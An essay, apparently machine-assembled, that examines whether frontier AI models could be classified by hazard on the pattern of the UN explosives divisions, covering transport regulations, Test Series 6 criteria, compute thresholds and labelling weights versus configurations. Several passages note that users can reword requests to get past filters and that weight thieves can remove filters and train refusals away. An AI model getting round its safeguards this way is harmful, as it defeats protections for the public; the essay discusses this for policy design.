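# Classifying frontier AI models by hazard: the UN explosives divisions as a template

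## Background: explosives divisions and frontier AI models

The UN Model Regulations are the United Nations' recommended rules for transporting dangerous goods, such as petrol, chlorine, fireworks and dynamite. They sort goods into nine classes by type of hazard. Explosives make up Class 1, which has six divisions based on what the packaged product does when it catches fire or goes off. Division 1.3, for example, is for products that burn fiercely but do not explode all at once. A product's division determines the duties of everyone who later packs, loads or stows it.

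Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some of them could help a person do serious harm. Their developers publish policies on this risk, but each developer uses its own categories, and there is no shared set of divisions. A scheme like the one for explosives would sort these models by what they can do and how people could misuse them. Whether it could work depends first on how the explosives scheme works.

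### How a recommendation becomes law

A UN committee of experts published the first recommendations on dangerous goods in 1956, and since 1996 it has issued them as model regulations. The United Nations' *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2019) is not binding, but it is written with "shall" rather than "should" throughout so that governments can use the text directly in their own rules.

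The Model Regulations are not binding by themselves. Each mode of transport has its own binding document, into which the responsible bodies copy the UN text. According to the Secretary-General's report on the twenty-third edition, the United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025), the sea code applies to the 167 parties to the convention on safety of life at sea, and the air instructions apply to 193 states. The road agreement, ADR, had 54 parties at the time of the report, and the rail regulations, RID, had 46.

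The committee adopted its next round of changes on 6 December 2024, and the United Nations (2025) published them as the twenty-fourth revised edition. The main changes concern batteries, tanks, packagings and samples of energetic material, and the published list includes no changes to the definitions of the six divisions. Road and rail are due to move to this edition on 1 January 2027. For road, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the UN notified governments of the amendments on 1 July 2026, and the amendments bind all 55 parties from January unless at least five object within three months. The rail rule, described in the rail organisation's notice, OTIF (2026), exempts only the states that object in time. Both systems treat silence as consent, which largely explains how a recommendation can become law in dozens of countries about two years after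 a committee agrees it.

Domestic law is updated more slowly. In 2025, the Secretary-General reported that US rules followed the twenty-second edition, while two Chinese national standards, then under revision, still followed the sixteenth. According to the report, such gaps still cause problems in international trade, particularly when a load switches between modes of transport.

### The six divisions

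| Division | Hazard | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Mass explosion | Dynamite, TNT, black powder |
| 1.2 | Projection (flying fragments), but no mass explosion | Some ammunition, large display fireworks |
| 1.3 | Fire, with minor blast, minor projection or both, but no mass explosion | Many fireworks, some propellants |
| 1.4 | Only a small hazard, largely confined to the package | Small consumer fireworks |
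| 1.5 | Mass explosion, but the substance is so insensitive that it is very unlikely to start in normal transport | Some blasting explosives |
| 1.6 | Extremely insensitive articles; no mass explosion, and at most one article explodes | Some military munitions |

The division numbers name kinds of effect. Unlike the numbered safety levels of some AI developers, they are not in order of severity. Division 1.5 comes after 1.4, for example, but shares the mass explosion hazard of 1.1.

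Division 1.3 covers substances and articles with a fire hazard and either a minor blast hazard, a minor projection hazard or both, but no mass explosion hazard. A product belongs in the division if it produces "considerable radiant heat", or if its items "burn one after another, producing minor blast or projection effects or both".

The first branch concerns heat at a distance. A stack of burning propellant may burn people or ignite the next stack from many metres away, even if it throws nothing. The second branch concerns timing. A box of fireworks can contain a lot of energy, but if the items go off in turn, they release it in small amounts over seconds or minutes rather than in one large blast.

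Fireworks are the most familiar goods in Division 1.3. An older edition of the rail rules, in the chapter *Class specific provisions*, has a table of default classifications that a shipper without test results may use if the authority agrees. Fountains with a kilogram or more of pyrotechnic substance are in 1.3. So are most rockets with over 20 grams of it, if no more than a quarter is flash composition, the fast powder that makes the bang. A colour shell under 180 millimetres across with limited flash composition is normally in 1.3, and a larger one is in 1.1. The UN's list of dangerous goods also has Division 1.3 entries for smokeless powder, rocket motors and signal flares.

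The table's entry for sparklers shows that a firework's division can depend on how it is packed. Perchlorate sparklers of up to 5 grams each are in Division 1.4 if there are no more than ten to a pack, but the same sparklers are in Division 1.3 if there are eleven. The table also applies only to fireworks packed in fibreboard boxes.

### Burning, detonating and exploding all at once

Deflagration is burning that spreads through a material more slowly than sound does. Each burning layer heats the next until it ignites. Detonation spreads faster than sound does in the material, driven by a shock wave that compresses the material so violently that it reacts as the wave passes. The energy from the reaction keeps the wave going. In TNT, the wave travels at nearly seven kilometres per second.

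A mass explosion is one that affects almost the entire load virtually at once. The definition does not depend on how the reaction travels.

As a rule of thumb, explosives that detonate belong in Division 1.1 and those that burn belong in Division 1.3. A stack of TNT detonates, for example, while a stack of fireworks usually burns. Black powder, or old-fashioned gunpowder, is the standard exception. It deflagrates, meaning that it burns with a subsonic flame front, but TT Club's *Class 1*, a guide from a transport insurer, lists it under Division 1.1 beside dynamite and TNT. The flame runs so quickly between the grains, and the hot gas builds up pressure so fast, that a packaged quantity can explode almost all at once.

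The classification codes also show that whether an explosive deflagrates or detonates does not determine its division. Each explosive has a division and a compatibility group, a letter indicating which explosives people may carry or store together. The United Nations text puts propellants and other deflagrating explosives in group C, whose codes run from 1.1C through 1.4C, so a deflagrating substance can be in the mass explosion division or in the mildest of the first four. Group D, for detonating explosives, includes both 1.1D and 1.4D but has no 1.3 code. Group D also includes black powder, even though it deflagrates.

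An explosive's division depends on the effect of the product as packed, which testers determine partly by setting fire to a stack of packages. The committee says in a note that Class 1 is unique among the classes because the type of packaging "frequently has a decisive effect on the hazard". This is the feature of the system that matters most for AI, where the equivalent of packaging is much less robust than a physical box.

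### Models, weights, safeguards and configurations

A modern AI model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the network on huge amounts of text, code and images, using an automatic procedure that makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the network's outputs. The trained weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers or alter it by training it further.

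*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the phrase "frontier AI" much of its regulatory meaning. The paper used it for highly capable foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. This is a reasonable way to define what a regulator should worry about, but it is awkward for a classification because the definition already includes the danger that a classifier is trying to determine. The plainer sense, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, leaves open whether the model is dangerous.

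Anderljung and colleagues also gave three reasons why such models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is difficult to prevent once a model is in use, and its capabilities are difficult to stop from spreading. Preventing misuse is also somewhat difficult with explosives, but unexpected dangers and uncontrolled spread are much smaller problems. A manufacturer who mixes a new propellant has a fair idea beforehand that it will burn, and the propellant can't be duplicated by copying a file.

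Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model. Some are built into the weights, chiefly through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Others are outside the weights: filters that block certain inputs and outputs, monitoring of how people use the model, and vetting of users before they get access. These external safeguards work only while the model runs on computers that someone responsible controls. A person who has the weights can leave the filters off and can often train the refusals away.

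A configuration is a model together with everything it runs with, including its tools, instructions, computing budget and safeguards. The same weights can answer questions in a chat window, or they can carry out a long task with no one watching each step if they are given a web browser, a place to run code and several hours of computing time. What the model can accomplish may differ greatly between the two. The configuration is the obvious AI counterpart to the packaged product, if there is one, but someone who steals the weights gets them without the rest of the configuration, including its safeguards.

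Developers' own safety policies already reflect most of these distinctions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their common components include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger further precautions; security for the weights; safeguards on deployed models; and conditions under which the developer would stop a deployment. These components provide some common ground to build on, but they do not amount to a shared scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the risks, the imagined routes to harm and the thresholds all vary from one developer's framework to another.

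### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that could do harm. Risk is how likely the harm is, and how bad it would be, in given circumstances. A pallet of display fireworks is the same hazard in an empty quarry as beside a school, but the risk is greater beside the school. The explosives divisions mainly describe hazard, so a product can keep the same division number from factory to ship to warehouse.

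The divisions do not separate hazard from risk perfectly. Divisions 1.5 and 1.6 both depend partly on how unlikely accidental initiation is, and probability belongs to risk. The drafters have also not always kept the two words apart. A note in the older rail text refers to "the risk from articles of Division 1.6", while the 2019 UN text uses "hazard" in the same sentence. Still, both divisions refer to normal conditions or to the nature of the article, not to a particular lorry on a particular road.

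Hazard and risk are harder to separate for AI models. A model's ability to give a novice working help with a dangerous pathogen is a hazard. The risk depends on how many people can use the model, how many of them want to misuse it this way, what the safeguards catch, and how well laboratories and health services can respond. It also depends on intention, which has little place in the explosives definitions because they concern ignition during transport, which is typically an accident. A model's safeguards, unlike explosives packaging, have to withstand users who try to persuade the model to help them.

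The Frontier Model Forum considers frontier AI frameworks especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk", meaning that it offers more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. This criterion makes sense for deciding which dangers to prioritize, but it is a troublesome basis for a label, because an unchanged model's marginal risk can fall when a competitor releases something equally capable. An explosive's division doesn't depend on which other explosives are on sale. An AI hazard division meant to stay with a model would likewise have to describe what the model can do, and leave the comparison with other tools to whoever decides on the precautions.

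### What a label is for

Classifying something is useful because most of the people who handle it cannot analyse it themselves. The UN committee wanted its labels to make dangerous goods recognisable from a distance by symbol, colour and shape, and wanted the colours to give a useful first guide to handling, stowage and segregation. Dockers and fire crews who see an orange diamond marked 1.3 do not need to know what perchlorate is. *How to transport dangerous goods*, a guide from Northern Ireland's official advice service for businesses, says goods are classified so that everyone in the supply chain, including the emergency authorities, understands exactly what the hazard is.

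Classification also saves work. According to TT Club's *Classification of Dangerous Goods*, shippers who make the proper checks can often rely on an established classification instead of running new tests. The rules are meant to make trade easier as well as safer. Their stated aim is to make transport feasible, and they bar only goods too dangerous to move.

AI models also have handlers in this sense. A cloud company may host another firm's weights, a hospital may buy access to a model, and a small software company may connect one to its customers' files. Each can currently either read the developer's safety documents, which are long and don't use a common scale, or trust the developer's claims. A label would let them act correctly without repeating the analysis, but only if it meant the same thing no matter who assigned it and the model they handled still behaved like the one the testers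 had examined.

A web search found no published proposal to classify AI models on the pattern of Division 1.3, though a single search could have missed one. The comparison should be read as an exercise rather than an established proposal.

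## Deciding what has to be classified

Before assigning a product to a division, regulators must decide whether the scheme covers it and what the label will describe. The explosives system has detailed rules for both decisions. These rules work well for dynamite and fireworks, but less well for industrial chemicals that happen to be explosive. AI models are more like those chemicals, because developers of general-purpose models are not trying to make weapons either.

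### How a substance gets into Class 1

The UN procedure has three steps, summarized in Oregon OSHA's *1910.1200 Hazard Communication* (2024), a draft workplace safety rule that adopts them. Testers first use Test Series 1 to find out whether a substance has explosive effects. They then carry out the acceptance procedure, Test Series 2 to 4, and finally use Test Series 5 to 7 to assign the substance to a division. The UN's *Manual of Tests and Criteria*, a companion to the Model Regulations, describes the methods.

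Series 1 has three kinds of test. In the gap test, testers fill a steel tube with the substance and set off a booster charge at one end to see whether a detonation travels through the substance. In the Koenen test, they heat a sample in a small steel tube with a narrow hole in its lid. If gas forms faster than it can escape through the hole, the tube bursts. In the time/pressure test, they ignite a sample in a closed vessel and record how the pressure rises. Under the scheme, a substance that reacts too weakly in all three tests counts as having no explosive properties.

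Series 2 repeats these tests under conditions that make a positive result harder to get. For example, testers put 50 millimetres of plastic between the booster and the sample, and the tube in the Koenen test has to burst with a vent hole at least 2 millimetres wide, instead of 1. A substance that reacts in Series 1 but not in Series 2 is explosive, but too insensitive for Class 1. It may still belong in another class, such as flammable solids, or in none.

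Series 3 and 4 identify goods that are too dangerous to carry. For Series 3, testers hit small samples of the substance with a falling weight, rub them, keep them at 75°C for two days and set fire to them. For Series 4, they heat finished articles and packages and drop them from 12 metres. Goods that fail cannot travel in that form, though the manufacturer may dilute or repack them and have them tested again.

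Not everything goes through all four series. Chemists can rule out many substances without testing them, because explosive behaviour is associated with particular chemical groups and these substances contain none of them. Substances manufactured for an explosive or pyrotechnic effect skip Series 1 and 2 and start at Series 3.

### Diluting or packing a product out of Class 1

Testers classify a product in the form in which it will be transported. The Oregon draft requires a solid chemical to be tested "as presented", and retested if a supplier changes its physical form in a way likely to alter the result materially. A manufacturer can therefore change the classification by adding water or wax, making the crystals coarser, or using smaller or weaker packages. If the change suppresses the explosive behaviour enough, the product leaves Class 1.

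In the early 1990s, Merrifield and Roberts, two specialists at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, listed dozens of products that leave the explosives class this way (*A Comparison of the Explosion Hazards Associated with the Transport of Explosives*). Even TNT travels as a flammable solid if it contains enough water, provided that a detonator cannot set it off and a powerful booster cannot make it detonate all at once.

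Package size matters because detonation dies out in a column of material narrower than a critical width, where too much energy escapes through the sides. Organic peroxides that can detonate travel in packages below this width. The same effect means that a sample can pass a laboratory test even though a large stack of the same material could detonate. Merrifield and Roberts gave the critical width of dense ammonium nitrate pellets as about a metre, far wider than a standard test tube.

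Some products outside Class 1 proved as dangerous as those inside it. One form of cellulose nitrate, which the rules treated as a flammable solid, could be at least as hazardous as some Division 1.3 propellants, depending on its packaging. Nitromethane, which is shipped as a flammable liquid, is difficult to detonate when pure, but two rail tank cars of it detonated in the United States in 1958. The second explosion, at Mount Pulaski in Illinois, killed two railway workers and injured about 40 residents roughly three quarters of a mile away.

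The labels were also misleading. Most wetted explosives are not flammable, yet they carried a flammable-solid label with no warning of explosion. The rules also did not require their packages to withstand a fire. The water can evaporate, and a strong package that keeps it in also makes any explosion more violent. Worst of all, some people regarded substances as completely harmless if they had failed to qualify for Class 1 and had no other listed hazard. Merrifield and Roberts concluded that the border between Class 1 and its neighbours needed more work and that some substances might have to return to Class 1.

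The paper is old, and the Oregon draft addresses several of its criticisms, though for workplaces rather than transport. The draft has a separate class for desensitized explosives, which excludes products that still explode en masse in Test Series 6. Suppliers must state the product's shelf life and explain how to check that the desensitizing agent is still there. A note in the draft covers chemicals that react in Series 2 but are not classified as explosives because of their Series 6 results. These "still have explosive properties", and the safety data sheet must disclose those properties. An AI scheme should copy this rule by requiring a record of what a model could do without its safeguards if those safeguards take it out of a division.

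### Which models enter the scheme

AI has no accepted counterpart to Test Series 1. Lawmakers have mostly relied on proxies, chiefly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review.

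California's heaviest obligations apply only to developers that also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects. New York's law also uses a $500 million revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Gate | Example | Known before training? | Main weakness |
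|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU (10²⁵), California (10²⁶) | Mostly | Misses capable models that took little compute |
| Developer's revenue | California, New York (over $500 million) | Yes | Unrelated to what the model can do |
| Developer's spending | Michigan bill ($100 million in a year, with $5 million on one model) | Yes | Misses more models as training gets cheaper |
| Capability screening | Thresholds in developers' own policies | No | Costs more, and weak testing gives false comfort |

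The Michigan figures come from Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which warns that differing state definitions will be hard to comply with.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments added a revenue threshold, then set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The threshold was never meant to measure danger. It is a reasonable way to decide who should write long reports, but a poor way to decide what needs a hazard label, because a developer's revenue doesn't change how dangerous its model is. A family fireworks workshop has to classify its shells just as a multinational does. Small companies can be spared some duties after classification.

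Compute at least concerns the model, and it is also convenient. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the law's definitions: developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the definitions should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify who is covered. A developer can plan its compute before training and count it afterwards. Capability screening does badly on the first criterion, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

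### What Anthropic's compute figures do to the gate

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is the most serious challenge so far to the compute gate. Public estimates of the compute had typically been too high, which also casts doubt on whether outsiders can verify the figure.

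The comparison with California's threshold appears fair. In the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. California's law also counts this stage.

Better training methods have kept some of Anthropic's most capable models below the law's threshold. A year earlier, the worry was that the law would cover too much. In its guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expected more models to cross the threshold as computing improved and investment continued.

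Anthropic may still be covered by the law, because California's definition of a developer depends on whether the company has trained, or begun to train, any model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and "most" leaves open that some of its models did. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, so on a plain reading a Claude model below the threshold would not need one. A company that kept every model below the threshold would fall outside the law entirely, however capable the models were.

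The strongest models may still be above the line. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan's wording doesn't rule out that Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful models, used more. Nesov then supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that later methods make training three times as efficient. A developer could now match it with 10²⁶. These figures are guesses, but they show the difficulty with any fixed threshold, which is that a model well above it can be matched within months by one that falls below it.

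Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, is a more direct measure of training but has a similar problem. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Almost all the improvement came from later training, so a gate at the end of pretraining would have treated the three versions alike.

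Lawmakers could lower the compute line, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal line of 10²⁵ FLOPs, saying it would burden small developers and favour rich ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks put leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken that comparison, since most of the 2026 Claude models were less than ten times above the proposed line, if they were above it at all. The burden on small developers is still a concern, but mainly if crossing the line brings the full set of duties at once.

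Merrifield and Roberts cite a UN rule that anyone with a substance suspected of having explosive characteristics should first consider it for Class 1. Many of these substances are ruled out after a few inexpensive tests. Training compute could likewise be grounds for suspecting that an AI model is hazardous, but it should not be the only grounds. Chemists have a physical reason to think that a molecule with no explosive groups will not explode, whereas a training run below 10²⁶ operations no longer gives comparable reassurance about a model. A workable entry rule would therefore also cover models that do well on quick general tests and models that a developer has derived from one already in the scheme. A short screen for dangerous capabilities would then serve the purpose of UN Test Series 1 and 2, and most models would leave the scheme at that stage with little paperwork.

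### Weights, configuration or service

A classifier who has decided that a model belongs in the scheme still has to decide what to label. There are three plausible candidates.

The weights are the most stable thing to classify, and a cryptographic fingerprint can show whether two copies are identical. But what the weights can do depends on the tools and computing time they run with.

The configuration is closer to the explosive as packed, and it is what most users encounter, but a developer can change it at any time, often without the user noticing. Some changes are unlikely to turn a harmless answer into a harmful one, such as the fast mode Anthropic sells with its newest models, which produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly. Giving a model a place to run code is more likely to change the hazard. A rule like the one in the Oregon draft, which calls for new tests only when a change is likely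 to alter the result materially, would separate many of these cases.

The service is what a customer signs up for. It consists of one or more configurations, an account, terms of use and a decision about who may join, and it can include more than one model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced the first Fable model in June 2026 and said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some sensitive topics. These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A label on the Fable 5 service would have had to cover both models and the mechanism that switched between them.

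### Would Fable and Mythos share a division?

Anthropic released a newer pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. They cost the same and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), are "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos does not have those safeguards (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026), and organizations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

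The explosives rules are a good reason to classify Fable and Mythos separately. Dry TNT is in Division 1.1, while wet TNT, which contains the same molecule, can be outside Class 1. If Fable's safeguards reliably prevent it from helping with a cyberattack, a software company that builds on Fable is handling a less hazardous product than a security firm that uses Mythos. Giving both products the same label would burden the software company with unnecessary precautions and remove a reason to build good safeguards. Merrifield and Roberts made a similar point about organic peroxides, where the most diluted products could travel in the largest packages. They argued that extending this approach to other substances would encourage manufacturers to ship safer formulations.

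The case for a shared division is that safeguards are less dependable than the water in TNT. Users can try thousands of wordings to get past Fable's filters. A developer can also weaken a filter by accident in an update, or on purpose because it blocks too many harmless requests. Anthropic said of the June release that, without safeguards, Fable 5's capabilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". On this view, the safeguards make accidents and misuse less likely but do not change the hazard.

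Labelling the services instead would not resolve the disagreement, and could even rank the two in the wrong order. Mythos goes to organizations that Anthropic has checked, while Fable goes to anyone. A few hundred vetted laboratories using the version without safeguards may well pose less risk than a very large public using the version with them. If vetting counted towards the division, Mythos could therefore receive the milder label even though it gives more help to anyone who wants to attack a network. A licence to buy explosives does not change the explosives, and vetting is better treated the same way, as a duty that follows from the division.

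The two answers are compatible if the scheme labels both the weights and the configuration. Fable and Mythos would then share a division for their weights. Their configurations would be in different divisions only if testers tried hard to defeat Fable's safeguards and failed. The burden of proof should be on the developer, as it is on a manufacturer who wants to take a wetted explosive out of Class 1.

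### Why the weights need their own label

Theft is the clearest reason to classify the weights as well as the configurations. The rerouting of sensitive queries in the June release happened outside the model, so a thief who copied the weights would leave it behind, without having to do anything as dangerous as drying stolen wetted TNT. It would make little difference whether the copy came from the computers that serve Fable or the ones that serve Mythos. If only the configurations had labels, the people guarding Fable's weights might protect them only as well as the milder label suggested.

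A developer that publishes a model's weights, like one whose weights are stolen, cannot control which configuration people run, so the weights label is the one that matters for an open model. A label based on the developer's own website, with its filters and monitoring, would describe only one of many possible uses.

Separate labels would also suit the people who handle models. A cloud company that stores weights needs to know how closely to guard them, and a hospital that buys access needs to know how the configuration behaves.

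Labelling the weights has drawbacks. Several leading models might fall into the most severe division, and the label would then do little to distinguish them. This is tolerable because the label's main use is deciding how securely to store a file, and files that could do equal damage need equal protection. The harder problem is that weights have no behaviour to test until someone runs them. Testers would need a reference configuration, just as explosives tests use a standard package and fire. It should have the external safeguards switched off, the refusals trained away as far as testers can manage, and the tools and computing time that a capable thief could plausibly supply.

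## Testing an explosive and assigning it to Division 1.3

A product placed in Class 1 still needs a division, which for most products comes from Test Series 6. Testers set off one package, then a stack of packages, and then burn another stack over a large fire. They assign the product to whichever of Divisions 1.1 to 1.4 best matches what happened. Divisions 1.5 and 1.6 have their own tests.

The figures below are from the seventh edition of the *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (United Nations, 2019), which an eighth edition has since replaced. The limits are very likely still in force, because neither the changes the UN committee drafted in late 2022 nor the main changes the UN lists for the latest amendment, adopted in December 2024, alter Test Series 6.

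### One package, then a stack

The single package test, 6(a), shows whether everything in a package explodes together. Testers place the package on a steel plate and surround it with boxes of earth or sand, at least half a metre deep on every side. The boxes are similar in size and shape to the package, so they confine it much as other packages would in the middle of a load.

The testers then set off the contents from inside. They use a standard detonator for a substance meant to detonate and an igniter just strong enough to light a substance meant to burn. For a chemical not intended as an explosive, they try the detonator first and then, if nothing explodes, the igniter. For articles such as fireworks or cartridges, they set off one item near the middle of the package, using its own fuse or primer if they can.

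After each trial, testers look for a crater, damage to the steel plate and scattered sand, and they may measure the blast. If these signs indicate a mass explosion, the product is a candidate for Division 1.1. Testers run three trials unless an earlier one is decisive.

The stack test, 6(b), shows whether an explosion spreads from one package to the next. Testers stack packages to a total volume of 0.15 cubic metres, about the capacity of a bathtub, and surround the stack with a metre of earth or sand. They then set off one package near the centre. If the contents of more than one package explode almost simultaneously, the product goes into Division 1.1.

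Testers cannot see this happen under a metre of sand, so they compare the damage with what a single package does. They look for an appreciably larger crater, appreciably more damage to the plate, or a significantly stronger blast. They again run three trials, or more if the results are ambiguous. The Manual has no worked examples for this test because the results depend too much on the particular packaging or article.

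### One propellant in two forms

The Manual gives examples of the single package test. In two of them, testers lit porous and non-porous forms of single-base propellant, a smokeless powder used in guns. Each form was packed in a 60-litre fibreboard drum and lit with an igniter, not a detonator. The non-porous form did not explode, which ruled out Division 1.1 at this stage, but the porous form did and became a candidate for that division.

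The likely reason is that a porous grain has far more surface area than a solid one of the same weight. Propellant burns at its surfaces, so the porous grain gives off gas faster, and the drum bursts before the gas can escape, much as it does with black powder.

Physical form can also matter in ways that are hard to guess. Hay and Watson carried out 49 burns of six gun propellants for the US Bureau of Mines and described them in *Scaling Studies of Thermal Radiation Flux from Burning Propellants* (1992). The coarse-grained propellants burned much faster than the fine-grained ones, though most people would probably expect the opposite because kindling burns faster than logs. A shipper therefore can't choose a propellant's division from its chemical name alone.

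### Which tests can be skipped

Testers normally run the tests in alphabetical order, but do not always need all of them. A package that holds only one article does not need the single package test, because there is nothing else inside for the explosion to reach. If the single package tests leave the outside of the package undamaged, or the contents explode too weakly to affect a neighbouring package, testers can skip the stack test. If practically the whole stack explodes at once, the product is in Division 1.1 and does not need the bonfire test.

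Testers can skip versions of the single package test based on results from the earlier series. If a detonation did not travel through the substance in the Series 1 gap test, they can leave out the detonator version. If the substance burned slowly or not at all in the Series 2 time/pressure test, they can leave out the igniter version.

In each case, testers skip a test because they already know enough about the result, but a test can also be skipped because of its cost. In the 1990s, governments argued over what to do with products that were too rare or expensive to burn, and a Canadian coordinator collected their views in the United Nations' *Draft Amendments to Part 1 of the Manual of Tests and Criteria* (1997). Germany accepted smaller samples for technical reasons but not for purely economic ones. If expense made testing impossible, Germany wanted the product assigned to Division 1.1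 or the most dangerous division conceivable for it.

The 2019 rules contain a weaker version of this idea. Testers should normally test every type of packaging, but they need not do so for a product already going into Division 1.1. A manufacturer can therefore avoid some testing by accepting the label with the heaviest duties, but usually has to produce evidence to get a milder one.

### The bonfire test

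The bonfire test, 6(c), distinguishes Division 1.3 from the neighbouring divisions. Testers place the packages as close together as possible on a metal grid, above enough fuel to burn for at least 30 minutes. They use at least 0.15 cubic metres of product, or three packages if the packages are large. The fire has to engulf the packages and reach about 800°C.

Three upright aluminium sheets, called witness screens, stand 4 metres from the packages on three sides. Each is 2 metres square and 2 millimetres thick. A fragment that hits a screen hard enough leaves a dent or a hole, which testers can examine when the site is safe. Video cameras record the flames and anything that flies past the screens.

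Testers normally light only one bonfire. They repeat the test with more fuel or a different method if a significant amount of explosive remains, and they run a further test if the result does not show which division the explosive belongs in. They should not test in winds above 6 metres per second. HSE's *FAQs for conducting UN Test Series 6(c)*, guidance from the British regulator, warns that in stronger winds the heat may not set off all the items.

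Testers classify the product by checking for the worst outcome first and working down. A mass explosion puts it in Division 1.1. The general definition of a mass explosion refers to almost the entire load, but the bonfire criteria are slightly broader. They require only that a substantial proportion explodes, if it is sensible to assess the danger by assuming that the whole load could explode together.

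If there was no mass explosion, testers examine the screens and search the ground for fragments. A hole in any screen puts the product in Division 1.2. So does a metal fragment with more than 20 joules of energy, about as much as a 2-kilogram weight has after falling a metre. To check the energy, testers weigh the fragment, measure how far it flew, and look up the two figures on a graph. A 100-gram fragment is over the limit if it lands more than 35.6 metres away, and a 500-gram fragment is over it at more than 8.9 metres.

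A product that avoids both divisions goes into Division 1.3 if it produces a fireball or jet of flame that reaches beyond a witness screen, throws a burning piece more than 15 metres, or burns at a rate faster than 100 kilograms in 35 seconds. For articles and low-energy substances, testers can measure heat instead of burning time. The limit is 4 kilowatts per square metre above the heat of the bonfire, roughly four times the strength of midday sunlight, measured 15 metres away during the fiercest five seconds.

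Lower limits then separate ordinary Division 1.4 goods from those in compatibility group S, the mildest group. If a group S item goes off by accident, its effects should stay inside the package.

| Effect in the bonfire test | Division 1.2 | Division 1.3 | Division 1.4, not group S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to a witness screen | Any hole | | Dent deeper than 4 mm |
| Energy of a metal fragment | Over 20 J | | Over 8 J |
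| Fireball or jet of flame | | Beyond a screen | Over 1 m from the bonfire's flames |
| Distance of a burning projection | | Over 15 m | Over 5 m |
| Burning time for 100 kg | | Under 35 s | Under 330 s |

An explosive needs to meet only one of a division's criteria to be assigned to it, and if it qualifies for more than one division, it goes in the most severe. A box of fireworks that burns gently but throws one star 16 metres is in Division 1.3. If the same box also sends a fragment through a screen, it is in Division 1.2.

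Products below all these limits normally go into 1.4S. Some can leave Class 1 if they have no hazardous effects. Musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance, is one of the Manual's examples. In the single package test, a 50-kilogram drum of it only decomposed locally, whether testers used a detonator or an igniter. Three drums on a bonfire burned slowly, so musk xylene is not in Class 1.

A product made for an explosive or pyrotechnic effect is harder to exclude from Class 1. Testers usually have to set off the device without its packaging, and it stays in Class 1 if it causes any projection, fire, smoke, heat or loud noise outside the device.

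### How burning time becomes heat

The limit of 35 seconds is a substitute for a heat measurement. A burning load gives off a certain amount of energy, and the faster it burns, the more heat reaches a person nearby each second. The Manual's formula for the heat is:

F = CE / (4πR²T)

F is the average heat reaching each square metre, E is the total energy in the product, R is the distance from the fire, T is the burning time and C is a constant, 0.33. Since 4πR² is the area of a sphere of radius R, the formula spreads a third of the energy evenly over that sphere and over the burning time.

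The standard case is 100 kilograms of a product that releases 12,500 joules per gram, or 1.25 billion joules in total. If it burns in 35 seconds, the heat at 15 metres is:

F = 0.33 × 1,250,000,000 / (4π × 15² × 35) ≈ 4,170 watts per square metre

Dividing by 1,000 gives about 4.2 kilowatts per square metre, close to the limit of 4. The lower limit of 330 seconds corresponds to the same heat at 5 metres. Cutting the distance to a third makes the heat nine times as strong, so the load has to take about nine times as long to burn.

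Testers can lower the limit for products that contain less energy per gram. For a product with 8,372 joules per gram instead of 12,500, the limit falls from 35 seconds to 23.4. The product can burn faster without being assigned to Division 1.3, because each gram gives off less heat.

### Classifying two 50-kilogram loads

Testers often burn less or more than 100 kilograms, so the Manual has a table of limits for other amounts.

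| Mass burned | Division 1.3 if it burns in under | Division 1.4, not group S, if it burns in under |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 21.7 s | 195 s |
| 50 kg | 29.6 s | 266 s |
| 100 kg | 35 s | 330 s |
| 200 kg | 46.3 s | 419 s |
| 500 kg | 63.3 s | 569 s |

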